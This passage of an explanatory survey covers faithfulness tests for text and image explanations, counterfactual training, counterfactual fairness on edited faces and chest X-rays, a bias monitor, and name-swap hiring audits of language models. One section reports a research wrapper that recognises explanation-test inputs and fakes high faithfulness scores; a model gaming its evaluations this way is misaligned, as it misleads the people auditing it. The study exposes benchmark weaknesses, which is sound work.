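They trained BERT and RoBERTa models on SNLI and SST-2 with ten seeds each, removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random, and recorded how far accuracy fell. Every method removed the same share of tokens, so differences between methods indicate how much each kind of gap differs from the inputs a model was trained on. For models with ordinary training, accuracy fell least with blocked attention and mask tokens. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeros than with mask tokens.

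Filling the gaps with plausible words is meant to keep the text natural, but it did worst, often by more than ten points. Hase and colleagues took the majority prediction over ten random removals of each text for the other four methods, but used a single removal for this one because it is so slow. This biased the comparison against it, since a majority of ten predictions is usually more accurate than a single one.

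Training on inputs with words removed made far more difference than the choice of removal method. It raised BERT's accuracy on SNLI texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the four removal methods that were fast enough to use in training. When 80% of the tokens were removed, blocking attention to them still gave accuracy 2.23 points higher than replacing them with zeros.

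Accuracy is only an indirect sign that a model has learned to handle inputs with words removed, and Hase and colleagues cannot guarantee that the random seed no longer influences the explanations. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also fine-tunes the model on masked text, but adds a statistical test of whether masked inputs are still out-of-distribution for it.

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, avoid fragments by changing the vector that represents the text inside the model instead of the text itself. They replace the part of the vector that reveals an attribute, such as gender, with an estimate based on real texts that have a different value of the attribute. This can show how a classifier responds to gender as a whole, but it does not identify which word in the text mattered.

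### Why the explanation scores got worse

Hase and colleagues searched directly for good explanations. Their simplest method, random search, tries up to 1,000 sets of words for each text and keeps the one with the best score. The table compares ordinary models with those trained on fragments. MultiRC, like BoolQ, tests reading comprehension.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
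|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 → 85.08 | −1.54 → 15.38 | 87.36 → 84.63 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 → 73.76 | −0.58 → −2.51 | 55.78 → 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 → 57.35 | −17.05 → −12.69 | 42.81 → 26.48 |
| FEVER | 89.66 → 89.72 | −1.51 → −1.24 | 32.47 → 18.84 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 → 67.76 | −7.42 → −5.97 | 35.29 → 22.19 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 → 92.43 | −0.91 → 2.70 | 56.11 → 48.98 |

Comprehensiveness got worse on every dataset. Sufficiency got much worse on SNLI and changed less on the other datasets, with a slight improvement on BoolQ. Taken at face value, these results mean the new training made the models harder to explain.

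Hase and colleagues interpret these results differently. They argue that an ordinary model responds erratically to fragments, so a search through many of them will eventually find one that happens to push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. The resulting low sufficiency score then reflects a quirk of the model. A model trained on fragments has fewer such quirks, so its score more accurately reflects how well a few words can support a prediction.

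The SNLI result makes this plausible. A sentence pair in that dataset has about 24 words, so an explanation that highlights 5% of them contains only two. Two words can seldom establish whether one sentence follows from another, yet the ordinary models were on average slightly more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole pair. A sensible reader would be less confident with only those words, so a loss of 15 points is more reasonable. Some of the ordinary models' confidence could come from real shortcuts, however, since a single word in an SNLI hypothesis is often enough to predict the label.

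Two other results in the same study support their reading. On short SST-2 sentences, Hase and colleagues checked every possible set of words, and the best achievable sufficiency still worsened from −0.91 to 2.68 after the new training. The models had therefore changed, and the search had not become less effective. Integrated gradients, which ranks words without using the sufficiency score, improved on that score after the new training on all five datasets for which they report it, including a change from 43.76 to 32.91 on SNLI. This is what one would expect if the ordinary models' good scores depended on a search that could find quirks in their behavior.

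Hase and colleagues recommend the new training because explanations of the resulting model reflect what it learned, whether the scores rise or fall. A bad score is still not a sign of quality. The two columns of scores describe different models, and a model that really spread its decision over many words would also score badly on sufficiency.

They also recommend searching for the explanation with the best score, using an improved method that starts from ten random sets of words and keeps swapping words in and out as long as the score improves. This is harder to accept, because the training copies lose words at random while the search picks the most extreme of up to 1,000 fragments, so some quirks may survive the training. The score is also no longer independent evidence that an explanation is good once the search has optimised it.

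### Social alignment and faithfulness

An explanation can be socially aligned without being faithful. In the single-word example, the score of 0.05 for "dull" correctly measures the effect of replacing the word with a mask, but people will misread it. Training on fragments removes the cause of the misreading, but it doesn't show that the model handles a full text the way its outputs on fragments suggest.

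Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far apart the two can be. They wrapped a classifier in a program that first guesses what kind of input it has received:

1. If the input looks like a normal text, the original classifier answers.
2. If it looks like the highlighted words alone, the program reports complete confidence in the original answer.
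3. If it looks like a text without its highlighted words, the program reports no confidence in that answer.

Highlighted words and leftovers are easy to tell from normal text, so the program rarely misclassifies an input. On film reviews, the wrapped classifier was exactly as accurate as before and gave the same explanations for normal texts, but its average comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on attention and from 0.26 to 0.83 for those based on integrated gradients. Even for words highlighted at random, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, far above the best score without the wrapper, 0.38.

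A model trained on fragments could in principle do the same thing. Fragments are no longer out-of-distribution for it, but they are still easy to recognise, and training does not force the network to process them as it processes whole texts. Hsia and colleagues designed their wrapper to cheat, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme. However, developers can build models that rely on features they should not use but appear harmless when explained by methods that perturb inputs.

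### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tackled the out-of-distribution problem three years before Hase and colleagues, with a test for image explanations called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An explanation method first ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the image set's average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy falls sharply, the explanation method must have found pixels that carried useful information.

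A network that scored 76.68% on intact ImageNet photographs scored 0.5% after 90% of the pixels were replaced at random. A new network trained on images altered in the same way scored 63.53%. The altered images therefore still held enough information to classify most of them, and the first network failed mostly because it had not been trained on such images.

Hooker and colleagues also built artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Removing features in that order still lowered accuracy quickly if they didn't retrain the model, which made the ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy fell only after they had removed all the useless features, 75% of the total.

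On three photo datasets, three common explanation methods, including integrated gradients, did no better under ROAR than a random ranking of pixels or a filter that marks edges. Two methods that average many noisy versions of an explanation did much better than random.

The objection about different models applies more strongly to ROAR than to Hase and colleagues' method, because nobody uses ROAR's retrained network to make decisions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations describe a different network. Suppose a review classifier relies on the word "horror", and an explanation correctly identifies it. ROAR deletes "horror" from every review and trains a new classifier, which learns to use "dull" instead and does just as well. The correct explanation would then score poorly. ROAR measures whether the highlighted features are hard to replace, which depends on the data as much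 as on the model.

The shape of the removed area matters too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; appeared at a workshop in 2026) compared two ways of randomly removing pixels from photographs of birds. These are the retrained network's accuracies, in percent.

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
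| One rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Neither choice depends on the classifier, but by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a far better explanation, because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours unless they are missing too. Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of real explanation methods, which makes the removed areas more compact. The blur doesn't use the model, so it cannot add information about it, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A similar smoothing method did so in 74. A later variant of the test, designed to avoid some of ROAR's flaws, had the same bias.

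Retraining can also leak the label through the shape of what was deleted. If an explanation for a handwritten 6 marks the whole stroke, deleting the stroke leaves a gap in the shape of a 6, and a retrained network can learn to identify the digit from the gap. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on inputs with parts removed at random, much as Hase and colleagues do. To score an explanation, they delete a random portion of what it highlights, never more than was removed during fine-tuning, so that the inputs stay similar to those the copy was trained on. They use the same copy to evaluate every explanation method.

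The researchers tested their measure, F-Fidelity, by taking good explanations and replacing increasing amounts of each with noise, so that the correct ranking was known in advance. On small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection, the measures gave very different results. A score of −1 meant a perfect ranking and +1 an exactly reversed one. For one popular explanation method, F-Fidelity scored −0.60, plain removal 0.81 and ROAR 0.99.

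On two text datasets, by contrast, plain removal did about as well as F-Fidelity, and both ranked the explanations almost perfectly. The out-of-distribution problem may therefore matter less for text if the aim is only to tell a good explanation from a noisier version of itself. Comparing different methods or trusting the size of a score is harder, and that is where Hase and colleagues found large changes. F-Fidelity also scores explanations with a fine-tuned copy of the model, so the model tested still differs from the model in use, though probably less than a network trained from scratch would.

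### A different method with the same name

Another group, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), use the name "counterfactual training" in *Counterfactual Training* for a method that doesn't remove words. The method works with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a person to get a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would approve the loan if their debt were lower by a certain amount. Such advice is of little use if it describes a customer unlike any real one or requires an impossible change, such as becoming younger.

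Earlier research mostly looked for better ways to search for such advice after training. Altmeyer and colleagues instead change the classifier so that an ordinary search finds good advice:

1. Take a training example $x$, such as a rejected applicant, and a different class $k$, such as "approved".
2. Change the example's features step by step, following the model's gradients, until the model assigns it to class $k$. The result is the counterfactual $x'$.
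3. Draw a real example $x^+$ of class $k$.
4. Adjust the model to score the real example higher for class $k$ and the artificial one lower.

If $M(x)_k$ is the model's raw score for class $k$, the last step adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(M(x')_k - M(x^+)_k\right)$$

to the ordinary classification loss, where $\lambda$ sets its weight. As training goes on, cheap and unrealistic changes stop working, and the search has to move towards profiles that resemble real approved applicants. A further penalty uses examples from early in the search, when no feature has changed by more than a small amount. These keep their original label, which makes them label-preserving edits that teach the model to ignore tiny changes.

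To protect a feature such as age, the program sets the real example's age equal to the counterfactual's before it computes the penalty. This makes the model less likely to use age to tell the two apart. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this lowers a linear classifier's sensitivity to the protected feature relative to the other features, under assumptions about how the data are distributed.

The experiments cover nine datasets, four of them artificial. The table shows the other five and compares small neural networks with and without the new training. Implausibility is the average distance between a counterfactual and real examples of the target class. Cost is the distance between the original input and the counterfactual when the protected feature cannot change. The protected feature was age, except for the handwritten digits, where the top and bottom rows of pixels were protected.

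| Data | Change in implausibility | Change in cost | Sensitivity to protected feature | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | −0.2% | −4.0% | 0.74 → 0.48 | 99% → 70% |
| California housing | −10.7% | −44.2% | 0.05 → 0.04 | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | −10.1% | +18.2% | 0.20 → 0.00 | 100% → 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −10.7% | −66.0% | 0.16 → 0.71 | 100% → 97% |
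| Handwritten digits | −6.4% | +35.1% | 0.35 → 0.17 | 100% → 100% |

The two changes for Adult are too small to distinguish from chance. Altmeyer and colleagues report that implausibility typically fell by about 10% on real tabular datasets. It fell by up to 90% on an artificial dataset of concentric circles, according to a second measure of implausibility.

The changes needed to reverse a decision became smaller on some datasets and larger on others. The increases are probably due to the changes being more realistic, since the ordinary networks reversed their decisions after small changes that no real case would show. The averages leave out failed searches. On Adult and credit card default, more than a quarter of the searches found no change that would reverse the decision, so a rejected applicant might get no advice. Longer searches could reduce that share.

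The results were strangest on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where advice that left age unchanged required much smaller changes to other inputs than before. This suggests that the model relies less on age, but its measured sensitivity to age more than quadrupled. Its accuracy on ordinary test data also fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the data may violate their assumptions, that the rest of the training may outweigh the protection, or that the baseline for integrated gradients, which they used to measure sensitivity, may not suit this dataset.

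They also warn that protecting age does not protect against proxies for it, and that a bank could use the method to steer its advice towards features that disadvantaged applicants find hardest to change. In the Adult data, for instance, education can change in theory, but a poor applicant may be unable to afford it.

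## Equal predictions on edited faces and scans, and equal error rates between groups

A classifier that ignores a protected feature can still use its proxies, and in a photograph the feature and its proxies are hard to separate. No real photo shows the same person with the other sex's jaw, skin and hairline, so Jung, Yu and colleagues made such photos with an image editor for *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2024). They wanted to find out whether a classifier that gives the same answer for both versions of a face also makes errors equally often for men and women. Earlier work, including Counterfactual Interpolation Augmentation, had mostly used generated faces for training.

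### Making and checking the edited faces

Jung and colleagues used test photographs from CelebA and from LFW, another collection of faces. The classifier has to detect blond hair in CelebA and a smile in LFW. The team gave each photo to InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written instructions, with the prompt "turn the woman into a man" or the reverse. This gave 720 pairs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, with equal numbers of each combination of label and sex.

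Five annotators then judged every pair. Following written guidelines, they checked whether nine visible traits that differ between the sexes, such as facial hair, jawline and hairline, had changed correctly while the rest of the face stayed the same. The guidelines also allowed makeup to change, because the editor tended to remove it from women's faces. Only pairs with at least three "correct" votes were kept, 230 from CelebA and 144 from LFW. In CelebA the annotators rejected 80% of the edited men but only 57% of the edited women, so about two thirds of the remaining pairs began as photos of women.

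Five new annotators checked the remaining pairs and found that sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. On average, blond hair, grey hair and smiles had stayed the same in 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs.

### Agreement on pairs and gaps in error rates

The first measure below is the share of edited pairs on which the prediction changes. The second is the difference between the sexes in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger, on the ordinary test photos. Equalized odds requires this second measure to be zero.

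Ordinary training is the baseline. Augmentation adds unfiltered edited copies of the training photos, made with the same editor. Pairing penalises the squared difference between the outputs for a photo and its edited copy, much like Garg and colleagues' penalty for text. SenSeI and LASSI are older methods that make a network less sensitive to the protected attribute in other ways. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over four runs.

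| Training | CelebA pairs changed | LFW pairs changed | CelebA error gap | LFW error gap | CelebA accuracy | LFW accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26 | 18.06 | 47.10 | 7.66 | 95.53 | 90.85 |
| Augmentation | 4.65 | 12.15 | 44.71 | 7.86 | 95.41 | 90.34 |
| Pairing | 2.53 | 9.20 | 51.01 | 8.74 | 94.10 | 89.77 |
| SenSeI | 8.00 | 16.09 | 52.32 | 9.23 | 95.33 | 87.75 |
| LASSI | 9.69 | – | 31.79 | – | 91.07 | – |

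Pairing removed three quarters of the changed predictions on CelebA and half of them on LFW, but it did not shrink the gap in error rates on either dataset. Jung and colleagues say the gap got worse, but the increase on CelebA is about four points, and the gap after ordinary training had a standard deviation of 5.6 points between runs, so it is safer to say that the gap did not improve. Similarly, Garg and colleagues' strongest penalty had widened the differences between groups in how much abuse a toxicity classifier caught. LASSI narrowed the error gap by 15 points but barely changed the agreement on pairs.

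### Hair length

Suppose a classifier detects blond hair. It recognises 95% of blond people with long hair and 60% of those with short hair. It wrongly labels as blond 10% of non-blond people with long hair and 5% of those with short hair. Suppose also that 80% of the women and 20% of the men have long hair.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond, long hair: recognised | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 |
| Blond, short hair: recognised | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
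| True positive rate | 88% | 67% |
| Not blond, long hair: called blond | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Not blond, short hair: called blond | 1 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| False positive rate | 9% | 6% |

An editor changes the jaw, skin and beard in every photo and leaves the hair alone. The classifier uses only the hair, so it makes the same prediction for both versions of every face. It still misses 33% of blond men but only 12% of blond women.

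Jung and colleagues' theorem limits how large such a gap can be. They divide an image into a part $X_Y$ that shows the label, a part $X_A$ that shows the sensitive attribute $A$, and a part $X_G$ that shows some third attribute $G$, which varies with $A$ although $A$ does not cause it. A counterfactually fair classifier ignores $X_A$, so its prediction depends only on $X_Y$ and $X_G$. They also assume that, once the label is known, $X_Y$ is unrelated to both the group and $X_G$. The rate at which group $a$ receives prediction $y'$ when the true label is $y$ is then

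$$\sum_{X_Y} P(X_Y \mid Y=y)\sum_{X_G} P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G)\,P(X_G \mid A=a, Y=y).$$

Only the last factor differs between the groups. Both rates are therefore averages of the same numbers with different weights, and cannot be further apart than those numbers are:

$$\text{gap} \leq \sum_{X_Y} P(X_Y \mid Y=y)\max_{X_G,\,X_G'}\left|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G')\right|.$$

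In the example, hair length changes the chance of recognising a blond person by 35 points, so the gap in true positive rates between the groups can be at most 35 points. The gap is 21 points, because the share of people with long hair differs by 60 points between the groups, and 60% of 35 is 21. A classifier that ignored hair length would have no gap.

The theorem assumes that blond hair looks the same on men as on women, so it doesn't prove that hair length causes the gap on CelebA. If the men labelled blond tend to have darker hair than the women, their error rate could be higher for that reason.

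Jung and colleagues tested hair length directly by using a second editing program to lengthen or shorten the hair in 160 CelebA photos. The last row of the table shows their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, which trains a new network to imitate an ordinary classifier, called the teacher. The method averages the teacher's internal features for a photo and its edited copy, then trains the new network to produce that average for both.

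| Training | Pairs changed | Error gap | Predictions changed by hair length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26 | 47.10 | 15.27 |
| Pairing | 2.53 | 51.01 | 20.37 |
| Distillation | 4.44 | 13.23 | 10.85 |

Pairing made the classifier more dependent on hair length. Jung and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer use one shortcut relies more on another, so they chose an ordinary classifier as the teacher. Using a paired classifier as the teacher instead gave an error gap of 34.5 points, up from 13.2.

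The same pattern appeared in artificial data, where two kinds of visual distortion replaced sex and hair length. Pairing left an error gap of 33.2 points, compared with 27.5 for ordinary training and 7.3 for distillation.

Hair length is unlikely to be the whole explanation on CelebA, because distillation reduced the dependence on it by less than a third but cut the error gap by almost three quarters. Jung and colleagues found that hats and fringes were easier to detect from the paired network's internal features than hair length was. Both are also strongly linked to sex in CelebA. Another method, which makes a network's internal features similar across groups, did about as well on CelebA without a teacher that is less sensitive to hair length. When trained with edited copies, the network changed its answer on 3.87% of pairs and had an error gap of 14.36 points.

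Equal error rates don't guarantee agreement on pairs either. On LFW, the same method without edited copies reduced the error gap from 7.66 to 2.15 points, but its predictions still changed on 16% of the pairs. Jung and colleagues conclude that methods designed for group fairness barely affect agreement. That conclusion fits the results on LFW but not on CelebA, where this method more than halved the share of changed predictions.

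### The dispute over whether the two standards coincide

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in every group.

Their argument assumes that a person's background factors are independent of the sensitive attribute. If a predictor gives each person the same distribution of outputs whichever group they belong to, averaging over everyone's background factors gives both groups the same overall distribution, so counterfactual fairness implies parity. Kusner and colleagues had already given a condition for this in an appendix. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the implication for a model of university admissions in which no hidden factor influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables. In that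 model, unequal admission rates are evidence against counterfactual fairness, even if they arise because men and women apply to different departments.

To prove the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and define its output as the estimate of the background factor. A second predictor returns that estimate. Changing the group doesn't change the estimate, so the second predictor is counterfactually fair in the causal model they built. The proof fails if they can't choose the causal model.

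In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), one of the researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, objects that calling a number a "background factor" does not make it a cause of anything. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, but only when nothing confounds the attribute, the predictor uses only background factors that are independent of it, and every effect of the attribute counts as unfair. Versions of the definition that allow some effects of the attribute need not lead to parity.

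His counterexample to the converse is simplest when scores have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. Each person has one score they would get in group 0 and another they would get in group 1, with correlation $\rho$ between the two. A predictor that reports the actual score satisfies parity. But someone in group 0 who scores 2 would score $2\rho$ on average in group 1. The predictor is therefore counterfactually fair if $\rho = 1$ but not if $\rho = 0.5$, when this person's average score in group 1 would be 1. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so even an experiment could not reveal $\rho$.

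In the car insurance example, $X - A$ satisfies both standards because, under the equation $X = A + U$, each driver would have the same $U$ in either group. Silva argues that parity alone cannot establish this causal assumption.

Rosenblatt and Witter also tested algorithms on the law school data. One of Kusner and colleagues' fair models passed a statistical test for parity and the other clearly failed. Simply rescaling grades within each group achieved parity with an error of 0.919, between the errors of the two causal models (0.936 and 0.908). Silva replies that results from a possibly wrong causal model can't be used to judge the definition. His reply defends the definition, but anyone using it still has to find the right causal model.

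Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask instead which group measure fits which situation. They make three assumptions. Nothing in the model causes the sensitive attribute or confounds it. For people in the same group, all the information about the label lies in features that the attribute does not affect. And no two causal effects happen to cancel exactly, a condition called faithfulness, which rules out predictors such as $X - A$. Under these assumptions counterfactual fairness is equivalent to

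- demographic parity if the labels contain a certain measurement error, for example if police record one group's crimes more often although both groups commit them equally often;
- equalized odds if the label and the attribute both affect who enters the data, for example if only patients who had a laboratory test appear in it, and both illness and wealth make a test more likely;
- calibration if the other features and the attribute affect who enters the data, as when a bank has records only for the people who chose to use it. Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the same rate of positive outcomes in both groups.

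They checked this by adding an artificial sensitive attribute and each kind of bias to the Adult census data. The table shows the size of each gap, in percentage points, for a counterfactually fair predictor.

| Bias added | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on other features | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

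Each gap nearly vanishes where it should in theory, and the others stay large. The researchers knew which situation they were in because they had created the biases, but with real data someone has to decide which situation applies.

Jung and colleagues' results do not contradict this theory, which predicts equalized odds only when any open link between the attribute and the features it does not affect runs through the label. That condition fails here because hair length is linked to sex both among people with blond hair and among people without it.

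The disagreement then depends on whether sex causes hair length. Jung and colleagues define sex by visible bodily traits, and traits such as a beard do not affect hair length. Someone who also includes social conventions in the definition could say that being a woman leads many people to grow their hair long. A proper counterfactual would then often have a different hair length, and the classifier in the example would fail the test on pairs.

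### Generated chest X-rays

An editing program faces the same question every time it changes an image, and it may answer it by repeating the associations in its training data. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, studied this with chest X-rays from a collection called CheXpert. Their causal model has age as a cause of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and both age and effusion as causes of lung volume. They trained three versions of an image generator:

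- The deterministic version changes the chosen variable and holds the others fixed.
- The undirected version also updates every associated variable, without regard to which causes which.
- The causal version updates only the variables that the chosen one affects.

Adding or removing an effusion in an image should not change how old the patient appears. The next table shows the difference in years between the apparent age in the edited image and the correct age, and how often effusion wrongly changed when the researchers altered only lung volume.

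| Generator | Age error after changing effusion | Age error after changing lung volume | Effusion wrongly changed with lung volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 3.5 years | 3.7 years | 32% |
| Undirected | 9.7 years | 10.6 years | 56% |
| Causal | 3.8 years | 3.8 years | 31% |

An error of about three years is normal here, since the generators were off by that much even when given a target age. The undirected generator's error was much larger. Patients with effusions in CheXpert are older on average (63.1 years, against 58.7), so when it removed the disease it tended to make the patient look younger. The other two generators kept age nearly constant but still changed effusion in about three in ten of the images where it should have stayed the same.

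Ibrahim and colleagues then biased the training data so that most men were healthy and most women had effusions. They trained each generator on these data and used it to add images with the opposite pattern, either by editing real X-rays or by creating new ones. They then trained a classifier to detect effusions and tested it on MIMIC, a different collection. Only 10% of the CheXpert images had labels in this experiment. AUC is in percent, and the gaps are differences in performance between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

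| Added images | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| New, deterministic | 89.2 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| New, undirected | 89.0 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| New, causal | 89.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Edited, deterministic | 89.1 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Edited, undirected | 89.4 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Edited, causal | 89.7 | 1.9 | 6.7 |

All six methods improved the classifier on the new collection. The gap by sex, which the methods were meant to reduce, was small to begin with and hardly changed. The age gap fell more, though it fell least with the undirected generator, which produced healthy patients who were too young and sick patients who were too old. These gaps are differences in AUC, which does not depend on where a hospital sets the threshold, so they do not measure equalized odds.

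The causal generator did not clearly beat the deterministic one on fairness, and it depends on having the right causal model. When the researchers reversed the arrows in that model in an experiment with coloured digits, the generator did as badly as the worse of the other two generators on every test. No generator could make up for a complete lack of examples. When every man in the training data was healthy and every woman was ill, the classifier's AUC on CheXpert was 50.3%, about the same as guessing, and adding edited images from the causal generator raised it only to 52.7%.

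Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, had already warned that altered images are hardest to generate when the unwanted association is strongest, which is when they would be most useful. In one set of handwritten digits, the colours of the digit and its background matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary classifier scored 43.3% on test digits without this pattern, and adding poor images from a standard generator lowered that to 30.7%. Reddy and colleagues added two fixed networks that penalise their generator if the chosen feature doesn't change or if another one does. Training the classifier with images from this generator raised accuracy to 92.4%.

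Their result on faces is less convincing. Accuracy on blond men in CelebA rose from 70.6% to 79.6% after they added 10,000 generated images of blond men. But they tested only on blond men, so accuracy would also have risen if the classifier had just become more likely to label any man blond.

### What agreement on edited pairs can certify

If a classifier makes the same prediction for both images in every edited pair, it treats those pairs alike, provided the edits are correct. The paired classifier's 2.53% rate of changed predictions on CelebA amounts to about six of the 230 pairs. Even no changed predictions in 230 pairs would be compatible with a true rate of a little over 1%, and that result would apply only to faces like those that passed the filtering.

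Scores this low are also close to the error rate of the edits. The second group of annotators found that the edits had changed hair colour or smiles in roughly 4 to 6% of cases. If an edit turns blond hair brown, a good classifier should change its prediction, but the test would count the change as a failure.

Equal predictions don't have to be correct, either. Jung and colleagues' paired classifier was right on only 75.2% of the edited CelebA images. Since it changed its answer on 2.5% of pairs, it must have been wrong about both versions of at least 22% of the faces, assuming that the edits preserved hair colour. The test can also fail to detect damage from bad training copies. When Jung and colleagues artificially distorted 60% of the copies used for distillation, the share of changed predictions stayed at about 3%, but the error gap rose from 7.3 to 14.9 points.

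A classifier in use meets new people for whom nobody has made an edited copy. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, propose to monitor each prediction without one. They train a second network $\mathcal{A}$ to guess a person's group from the same inputs $x$ that the classifier $\mathcal{F}$ receives, and compute

$$\text{PS}(x) = |\nabla\mathcal{A}(x)| \cdot |\nabla\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

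The absolute value bars remove the signs of the gradients, so the result is high if the inputs that reveal the group also strongly affect the decision. When the result rises far above its usual level, the system raises an alarm and can pass the case to a human reviewer. The monitor doesn't require the person's group as an input, but it requires access to both networks' internals, so most outside auditors can't use it.

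Maughan and colleagues accept that the monitor will raise false alarms, because the second network learns associations that may not be causal. They say it will not miss violations as long as that network captures the associations correctly. This can fail in the insurance example if the group column is among the inputs, because the second network can rely on it alone and ignore car colour. The predictor $0.5X$, which charges drivers for their group through car colour, then has a sensitivity of zero, while the fair predictor $X - A$ sets off the alarm because it uses the group column. Training the second network without that column would force it to learn from car colour.

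On the Adult and COMPAS data, the fully trained monitor separated suspect predictions from others with an AUC between 66% and 78% (chance is 50%). A prediction counted as suspect if it differed from that of a second classifier, trained with copies in which only the group column had changed. Those copies leave proxies for group untouched, so the monitor may have been right in some cases counted as errors.

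The monitor's tendency to react to mere associations could be useful for photographs. A network that predicts sex from faces would probably use hair length, so the monitor could flag the blond-hair classifier even though the classifier gives the same prediction for both images in every edited pair. But Maughan and colleagues tested their method only on tabular data, and gradients for single pixels may be much noisier.

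## Changing names to test hiring decisions by language models

A name on a job application is much easier to change than a face in a photograph, and economists changed names to study employers long before language models screened applicants. Researchers now run the same test on the models. They have found a preference for White men, a preference against them, or no preference, depending on the model, the prompt and the question.

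### Field experiments with matched résumés

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each one a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered 1,300 newspaper advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, at a rate of roughly 9.7% against 6.5%. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference. The research network J-PAL reports that better credentials raised callbacks by 30% for White-sounding names but made no significant difference for African-American-sounding ones.

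In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names. Later research complicates this finding. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names also signal education, income and citizenship. An employer who ignores Lakisha's application may be reacting to her presumed race, her presumed background, or both. The experiment measures the effect of the name, whatever the employer infers from it.

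### Language models with and without company details

A language model acts as a résumé classifier when someone gives it a résumé and a job description and asks whether to interview the candidate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with about 120 real résumés from information technology workers. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate.

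In the simple setting the prompt contained little context. In the realistic settings they added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, and sometimes an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- an emphatic warning not to favour or disfavour any group, because of the legal consequences;
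- advice to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements;
- a long statement about equal opportunity.

The table averages Karvonen and Marks's results across the four instructions. The models answered only "yes" or "no", and the realistic prompt described jobs at Meta. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours Black candidates or women.

| Model | Accepted, simple (%) | Accepted, Meta (%) | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, Meta |
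|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84.2 | 67.7 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3 | 49.0 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 59.4 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6 | 53.5 | −0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8 | 83.1 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
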